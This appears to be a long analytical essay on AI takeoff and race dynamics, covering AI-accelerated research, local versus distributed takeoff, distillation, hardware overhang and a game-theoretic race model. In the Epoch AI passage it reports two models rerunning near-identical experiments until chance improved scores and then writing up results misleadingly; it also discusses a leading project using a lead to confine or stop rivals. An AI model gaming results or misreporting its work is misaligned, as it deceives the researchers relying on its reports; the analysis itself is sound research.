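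*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Capability depends on the computing power used for training as well as on better methods, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

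METR's result bears on whether *p* is above 1. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate is *a* · *x*^(*p* − 1), which rises with capability only if *p* is above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's own contribution alone doubled the growth rate while capability rose tenfold. Then *p* would be about 1.3. If capability had risen a hundredfold, *p* would be about 1.15. Capability has no agreed unit, so neither number is an estimate. The calculation also fails if *a* rose, and there are at least two reasons it might have.

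METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates AI's share of the speed-up at less than half. On his account, part of the acceleration depends on hardware purchases, which resemble Fermi's delayed neutrons more than his prompt ones.

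The other explanation is a single improvement in training method. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same training method later. In that case *a* jumped once at each company, and *p* could still be 1 or less. Several more years of data would help to separate the two explanations, because the growth rate would stay steady after a single jump but keep rising with a feedback loop.

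Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that METR's findings persuaded him strongly that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks a doubling of speed is enough to refute the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labour nearly worthless, though it does not exclude a shortage that starts to matter later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

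The automation of research is uneven, according to OpenAI's own figures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on these agents, which is hard to reconcile with the fizzle scenario, in which AI agents that do research would not be worth their cost.

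But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had warned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as task success rates, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In the equation, the success rates are evidence about *r*, the research effort that better AI supplies, but not about how fast new ideas are becoming harder to find.

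The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply the ideas too (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew of the human method did better but still fell short of it.

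This is one task with one human invention as the standard, and Owen and Bye emphasise that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier. Still, it suggests that people were essential to the loop in 2026. The value of *p* may change once AI rather than people supplies the ideas, so even a precise measurement today would not settle how fast an automated project would grow. The 2026 evidence counts heavily against very low returns. It is compatible with *p* somewhat below 1 and growing inputs, with *p* at 1 after a single jump, and with *p* above 1. It cannot show whether returns would stay high as capability rose by several orders of magnitude, which is what Thorstad asks for.

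The speed-up so far is also small compared with those in the early arguments about races. When progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, compared with 12.5 years at the fifty-fold speed-up used earlier. On nostalgebraist's reading of the data, the first company to speed up also didn't stay ahead. OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and overtook its rivals, but Anthropic accelerated about a year later and caught up.

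## Whether a leader's gains stay local or spread to rivals

A follower that learns nothing from the leader can at best keep the gap from growing, but real competitors often learn from each other. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others, given that people use what they know to discover more. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent.

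His explanation was that knowledge spreads between countries. China grew faster because it could easily import what richer countries had already worked out. But early humans and their relatives kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genes for better brains never spread to chimpanzees. If those genes had spread, no gap would have opened, no matter how much each improvement helped with the next.

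Two races with the same returns on cognitive reinvestment can end very differently. The intelligence explosion may happen inside one project (a local takeoff) or across many projects that trade their gains (a distributed takeoff).

### Two opposite scenarios

Yudkowsky described an extreme version of each.

| Condition | Local takeoff | Distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So varied that projects can hardly share improvements | Similar enough for AIs to swap code and knowledge freely |
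| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Developers sell most innovations |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of an AI's gains | Its own work on itself | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
| Projects that fall behind | A late jump in the leader's ability strands them | They catch up on cheap knowledge |
| Large AIs | Keep a single set of goals | Split into parts with goals of their own |
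| Result | A singleton | A lot of trade and no overall coordination |

He warned that these conditions need not go together. Projects could have very similar designs and still be secretive, for example.

To explain why a developer might sell an innovation, he gave the example of the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other books with the money. If an improvement is worth $1 million to each of 100 developers, its inventor gains $1 million by keeping it, and a little over $50 million by also selling it to the other 99 at half its value. But this assumes that the buyers remain customers. If the improvement would let its inventor overtake all of them for good, keeping it would be worth more than selling it.

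### The seven-day lead

In the local scenario, the nearest competitor may be only seven days behind. The leader's ability jumps late in the process, when it reaches superintelligence or understands proteins well enough to build molecular machinery. Because the leader makes this jump first, its seven-day lead becomes a "technological gulf", and it can then shut down, confine or slow any other project.

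A steady 50-fold speed-up would not be enough for this, because it would make seven days worth just under a year of ordinary progress. Making them worth ten years would take a speed-up of about 520 times. The scenario needs either a very steep jump or a leader that uses its week to interfere with its rivals. Interference is easier because the leader needs the advantage only once, after which its rivals are no longer improving.

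Yudkowsky thought that high enough returns would make the race winner-take-all almost regardless of other conditions. His example, which he considered too extreme to be plausible, was a simple trick that produces superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. A rival would be unlikely to find the trick in those five seconds, and the discoverer would not sell it, even for a billion dollars, because it could gain far more by keeping the trick secret until it worked. The only exception he allowed was that very large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts, which he doubted.

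The logic is sound, but it describes an extreme case. The outcome depends on whether the leader can exploit a discovery faster than others can copy or rediscover it. The example does not help with cases between five seconds, which is obviously fast enough, and fifty years, which obviously isn't.

### Hanson's case for a distributed takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of a live debate in 2011. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that growth might then be very fast. But he put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

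Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

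He also looked at the largest past jumps in growth. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly, and latecomers to both still did well. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. He called this a useful but weak guide because there were so few events. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origins of life and human minds, in which the newcomer had no partners to trade with. Neither could show that the other had picked the wrong comparison.

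Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about what intelligence consists of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many smaller features and pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If AIs improve mostly by adding content, and developers share standards, the whole industry may grow quickly without any project getting far ahead. A local takeoff would require a long series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson guessed that taking over the world would require some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky thought less of this growth would have to come from the intelligence explosion itself, because developers would first spend years pushing the AI to a critical point.

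In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about secrecy. Hanson said that companies try to keep secrets but fail, so teams rarely get very far ahead. In his view, a team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty of their own, so the overall advantage is small. Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency spends the money to keep its secrets and succeeds. Earlier, he had written that his core argument would still hold if an intelligence explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

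Shulman had argued that whoever could run copies of human brains 10 percent faster than anyone else would soon control the whole market for those copies. Yudkowsky conceded that this would probably not happen in practice, because real markets are inefficient. He mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the least productive took ten years to go out of business.

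### How far Yudkowsky moved

Yudkowsky's main argument for locality in 2008 was that AIs could not easily exchange what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, they are in effect thinking in different languages. The designs he had seen at conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine direct trade between any two. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge on a few, as users discover what works and standards take hold.

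By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers published the code and shared improvements. This and Hanson's point about convergence had shifted Yudkowsky "significantly" towards thinking a distributed takeoff "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he expected returns to be high enough to outweigh everything else. He also thought the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy, such as whether a "nice" project got a large enough research advantage.

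Hanson still worried about people in a distributed takeoff. AIs could pass improvements to one another but not to human brains, so humanity might resemble a poor country that no one can invest in. But he thought AIs would be reluctant to attack people, because that would threaten the laws and institutions that kept the peace among AIs.

### Similar designs and shared material

Hanson was right about convergence. Nearly all leading language models are versions of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train them first to predict text and then by trial and error on tasks. Ideas that improve one company's model will often improve another's.

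New ideas also spread faster now. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the first really capable open-weight reasoning model four months later.

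Hanson was less accurate about how AIs would learn. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and large language models have made that look much more plausible. But he also wrote that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and training on human text roughly achieves this. Since much of that text is available to every developer, this makes a distributed takeoff more likely.

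The number of projects is closer to Yudkowsky's local scenario. Only about nine developers, five American and four Chinese, account for nearly all the strongest models in Epoch AI's data.

### The present gaps in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are some of the strongest models that companies released between February and April 2026. The last column gives the range of statistical uncertainty.

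| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The ranges for the four American companies overlap so much that the index cannot reliably rank them. Even if the scores are taken at face value, the gaps between the companies are short. Meta's model scored slightly below one that OpenAI had released two months earlier.

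Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best of them were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers and sell access to. Its earlier estimate was three months.

How far open models lag depends a good deal on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may have trained on material similar to the public tests, so Epoch AI's average of four months could be too short. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025,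 when DeepSeek released its reasoning model.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability, and the gap is larger when progress is faster. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a version of GPT-5.4 that was only 3.4 months old. Both scored 51 on the index he used, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

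The gap may already be small enough for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they think nobody had used DeepSeek's 2025 model for economically valuable work.

### Copying a rival through its answers

Distillation is a way to train one model on the outputs of another. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, lists it among the main issues in the contest between open and closed models. In its simplest form it has four steps:

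1. The developer collects a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to a rival's model and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the model displays it.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

A weaker model can avoid searching for solutions by learning from a stronger rival's answers. Suppose the weaker model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, while the rival always succeeds. To learn from its own successes, the weaker model needs about 100 attempts for each solution, but it can get one from the rival by asking a single question.

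Distillation also gets around the barrier that Yudkowsky described in 2008. He expected AIs to relearn lessons from large datasets because they couldn't trade knowledge directly. Two models still store their concept of an apple differently, and a developer generally cannot move part of one model into another with a different design. But both models can read and write English and computer code, so one can learn from a dataset that a rival's AI wrote.

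A model distilled from a rival's answers tends to be weaker on tasks that the questions did not cover, and the answers do not reveal how the rival trained its model. A developer also can't distil a model it has no access to. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation rather than from published ideas and independent work.

### Selling the model and keeping the method

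In 2026, AI companies sell access to their models but keep the trained parameters and much of the research secret. Some of this secrecy shows in Epoch AI's data, which include estimates of the computing power used to train open models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

Companies usually don't give away their best work. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025, and the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. OpenAI had been selling access to a model about as strong as gpt-oss-120b since January.

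When a company uses a new model internally before selling it, the lead that matters for an intelligence explosion is larger than the one in public tests. For example, Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and without a score. But DeepMind gave up a large lead with AlphaFold by publishing its method and code in 2021.

The measured lags of roughly three to ten months therefore measure how long rivals take to catch up with companies that are still selling. A company that believed an explosion was close could stop releasing models. Rivals could then no longer distill its newest work and would have to rely on leaks, spying and their own research. But the company would lose revenue that pays for computing power, and its customers could move to models nearly as good. This makes withdrawal unattractive in a two-year explosion, even though rivals could copy the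 early gains several times over if the company kept selling. If the explosion took only a few weeks, the company would lose little by withdrawing, and most rivals could not catch up in time even if it kept selling.

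## Hardware overhang and the speed of the first breakthrough

What a leader can do before its rivals catch up depends partly on how much computing power already exists when it makes its breakthrough. In a talk in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the change following human-level AI would probably be gradual at first if the AI came early, and sudden if it came late.

### The argument from cheap hardware

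Shulman and Sandberg started from an argument made by several well-known writers on AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The argument was that hardware more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Someone would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years, so such an AI would probably exist before 2060.

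Critics usually attacked the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of the talk, he and Shulman found a real but often weak link between hardware and performance. Faster machines had helped with chess and computer vision, but better software often brought larger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence.

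They suspected that research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that have to follow one another. Researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last one, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

The evidence on hardware is out of date. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and since then more computing power has improved AI fairly reliably. But the main argument still applies, because it covers both a weak and a strong link between computing power and AI progress.

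### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, and the AI takes up nearly all of it. To run more copies, or faster ones, they have to wait for more hardware, so at first the intelligence explosion goes no faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

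If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insight. Whoever finds it has a hardware overhang and can immediately run many copies of the AI, a much faster copy, or a larger version.

For example, suppose $100 million buys a machine that could run one human-level AI, but nobody finds the software for another ten years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles five times during the delay, and $100 million then buys a machine that could run 32 copies. If the software had been ready at the start, the developer would have begun with one copy and grown gradually to 32 over the decade. After a twenty-year delay, the developer would start with 1,024 copies.

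Sandberg therefore thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. Someone pessimistic about software should expect a long wait and then a very sharp change.

The bottlenecks that create an overhang also limit what the discoverer can do with it. If research is slow because it has serial bottlenecks, 32 copies of a researcher will not make it 32 times faster. One copy that thinks 32 times as fast would do better, but it would still have to wait for experiments.

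Salamon wrote in 2011 that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, in which case there might already be enough hardware to run the first AIs at far above human speed. Her 2012 chapter with Muehlhauser emphasised that AIs could be copied to fill the available hardware and might soon outnumber people.

A hardware-limited race gives rivals some warning, since they can see a project buying an enormous computer. A rival with more money can then build a larger machine and overtake it. In a software-limited race, years of disappointing results look much the same whether the breakthrough is a decade or a week away. Sandberg feared that society would be unprepared and that there would be little time to make the AI docile. Each project also has a reason to skimp on safety, because a rival could find the same insight while the project is still testing.

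### Slower chips or emulated brains

Sandberg tentatively suggested preparing institutions for an unexpected late breakthrough by making researchers aware of the risk and creating incentives to limit arms races. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, so that whoever made the breakthrough would have less spare hardware. He doubted that either would happen. He thought few people would maintain costly protections for decades against something that seemed unlikely, and he questioned whether anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

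The alternative was to bring the change forward, while hardware was still scarce. Removing the software bottleneck directly would be very hard, since anyone who knew how would already have done it. Another route was whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a human brain in detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. This needs better scanners, more neuroscience and a lot of computing power, but not a theory of intelligence. Sandberg expected hardware to be the main limit on emulation, and thought more work on scanning could speed up its development immediately. He also thought emulations would be more docile than AI.

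The plan could fail if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck. Spare hardware would then accumulate while researchers worked out how neurons behave, and the first emulation would arrive with its own overhang. People might also learn enough about thinking from emulations to build AI. Sandberg considered this relatively good news, because the AI would come earlier, when there was less spare hardware.

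Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that competition would favour groups of related copies of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though their close internal cooperation could also help solve global coordination problems. Using emulations as a remedy could therefore replace a race between AI projects with a contest between these groups.

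### Rivals with the same spare hardware

A hardware overhang concerns computers worldwide, and the project that makes the first breakthrough may own only a few of them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* concludes that as soon as one powerful AI exists, many probably do, but they need not all belong to the same project.

Suppose that two projects each have enough hardware to run 32 copies of an AI, and that one of them finds the method for building it and keeps the method secret for three months. In that time its 32 copies do eight years of AI labour, while its rival has none. Without an overhang, it would have had only three months of labour from a single copy. Once the method leaks, the rival starts 32 copies of its own, and the leader keeps only what it has already gained. The overhang therefore increases how much the leader gains from each month of secrecy, without affecting how long the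 method stays secret.

The Toronto network of 2012 was a small example of hardware overhang. Anyone could already buy the graphics cards it used, and the team published its method. Other laboratories quickly adopted the method, and nobody kept a monopoly.

Hardware is much less evenly spread between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An American discoverer could therefore stay ahead by running more copies of its AI, even after a Chinese rival had learned the method.

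American companies are closer to one another. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it than others and can outbid them. If he is right, spare hardware would give these two companies a large advantage over everyone else but little advantage over each other.

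### Training a model and running it

Shulman and Sandberg do not distinguish in their cases between the computing power used to create an AI and the computing power used to run it. Developers today need very different amounts of each.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, records how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article's statement that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations in training, and that many used considerably less. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about 12,700 chips can do 10^26 operations in three months. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

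Better methods account for much of the recent progress. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that progress might speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Consistent with this, Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could accelerate other developers, which makes sense if those developers have enough chips to use it.

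This looks like the software-limited case, and backslashN worries that people could soon train dangerous models on smaller computing clusters that nobody monitors. But the statement covers only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the largest may have used more. The statement also leaves out the experiments that researchers run before they settle on a method. McCandlish still called computing power an important foundation of AI research, and a company with spare hardware would be unlikely to spend $10 billion a quarter on more.

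The hardware that trains a model can also run many copies of it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads, and running it takes about two for each token it writes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could do enough arithmetic to generate 90 trillion tokens, which is about 200,000 copies working non-stop at 50 tokens a second. Limited memory would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot, but the developer could still run far more than one copy. A hardware-limited project can therefore have an overhang too, if the limit comes from training the model rather than running it.

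Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of the high-bandwidth memory that limits chip production to calculate how many agents the coming hardware could support. Agents based on the most capable current models, running day and night, could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

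Very little of this hardware would be idle. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But an overhang only requires hardware that its owner can switch to a new use. A company that discovered how to build a much better AI researcher could take capacity away from its customers.

The present situation therefore combines parts of both cases. As in the software-limited case, developers could run huge numbers of copies as soon as they had a human-level AI. But no single missing insight has held the field back while hardware accumulated, and developers have deployed each improved model as it arrived. The first human-level AIs would probably replace slightly weaker ones on the same chips, so the jump would be smaller than in Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario, unless one discovery suddenly made the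 models much better.

Even the hardware-limited case would now be less gradual than they expected. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it grows 36-fold in three years, slightly more than the 32-fold growth over ten years in the earlier example. Most of the difference comes from companies buying more chips, so this growth requires more spending, unlike the 32 copies at the original cost, and would slow if investors lost confidence.

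### Could scarce computing power stop a software-only explosion?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an intelligence explosion in which AIs find better algorithms and training methods for existing hardware, so progress doesn't have to wait for new chips. The main objection in 2025 was that, beyond some point, extra researchers would have no computing power left for their experiments.

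Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a version of this objection from Epoch AI. It uses a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 at the start. The number ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is below 0, then *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The table holds computing power fixed. Its last column multiplies the maximum pace by three months, which gives the most software progress that a three-month lead could produce, measured in months at the original pace.

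| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Maximum pace | Most a 3-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.4 years |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 | 8 years |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 | 256 years |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit | no limit |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. It argued that, with that value, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

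Forethought replies that such studies compare factories in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. The objector can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. But over the previous decade the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, and algorithms still kept improving.

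The last reply is the most persuasive because it rests on AI's own record. Forethought also argues that a maximum pace below 10 is implausible, but this argument depends more on the intuitions of its author and the researchers he consulted. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. In such an explosion, software improvements alone would have the same effect in under a year as at least 100,000 times more training compute.

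The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic does little to narrow down the value of ρ. With computing power fixed, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure research labour accurately enough to tell these apart, and Anthropic's computing power was not fixed. The predictions for the two values differ clearly only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more, and by then a leader could already be using the advantage that the early writers feared.

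## The Racing to the Precipice model

The arguments so far concern what a lead would be worth. In October 2013, Armstrong and colleagues used game theory to work out how much risk teams would accept to finish first.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had announced a version in which the risk of catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, the exchange rate between risk and speed, how strongly each competitor wanted to be the first to build a safe AI, and random noise in development times. The 2013 model includes factors similar to the first three. It has no noise, so the team with the best score is certain to win, and it adds what teams know about each other as a factor. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Under most assumptions, the race in that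 model is at least as dangerous when small leads matter more.

### How the race works

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the winner an expected payoff of *s* and each loser (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the winner's in both cases. Winning is therefore worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing to an equally careful rival.

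Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6, and team B has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3. B wins although it is less capable, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, B expects a utility of 0.2 and A expects 0.1.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, and full precautions always lower a team's score by 1 point. If μ is 0.5, the most capable team possible would lose to the least capable one by taking full precautions while the other took none. If μ is 4, that point is only a quarter of the range of capability, so a strong team can often take full precautions and still win. Capability therefore matters more than cutting corners when μ is high. The results depend heavily on μ, which nobody has measured for real AI development.

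Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity towards each other. They leave out values of *e* above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game, in which no team can respond to a rival's choice.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

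### When nobody's capability is known

In this case a team does not know any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All teams are in the same position, so suppose they all choose the same *s* and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε.

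The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ for any number of teams. Adding teams means more rivals might be just ahead, but each is less likely to be the front-runner, and the two effects cancel out. Since winning is worth *es* more than losing, the expected gain is *es* × ε/μ.

The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Its AI is then less likely to succeed by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

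*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

The following example, which is not in the paper, shows how a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 might arrive there. If both teams start with full precautions, each has an expected utility of 0.5. One team does best by dropping to a safety level of 0.82, which raises its expected utility to 0.54. The other team's best reply is to drop to 0.70. The first team then drops to 0.62 and the second to 0.57. The drops get smaller, and both safety levels approach 0.5, the level that the formula gives. At that level, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected utility is only 0.25.

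### When each team knows its own capability

A team can now choose its safety level based on its capability, which Armstrong and colleagues call *x*. They look for a rule *s*(*x*) that every team would follow if the others did. Under such a rule, a more capable team always has a higher score, because a team whose extra capability lowered its score would not use all of it. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1), the chance that all its rivals are less capable.

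Suppose that the team lowers its safety level by ε. Slightly more capable rivals also take slightly more precautions, so their scores are not far ahead, and a small cut can take the team past more of them than it would if everyone were equally careful. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the team now beats rivals with capabilities up to *x* + ε/(1 − *s*′). This raises its chance of winning by

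(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2)/μ^(*n* − 1) × ε/(1 − *s*′)

As before, each unit of that chance is worth *es*. The cost is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway, or ε(*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1). Setting the two equal and cancelling gives

*e*(*n* − 1)*s*/(1 − *s*′) = *x*

The straight line *s* = *x*/*m* satisfies this equation if *m* = *en* − *e* + 1. So a team takes precautions in proportion to its capability until its capability reaches *m*, and takes full precautions above that. With two teams and full enmity, *m* is 2, and a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4.

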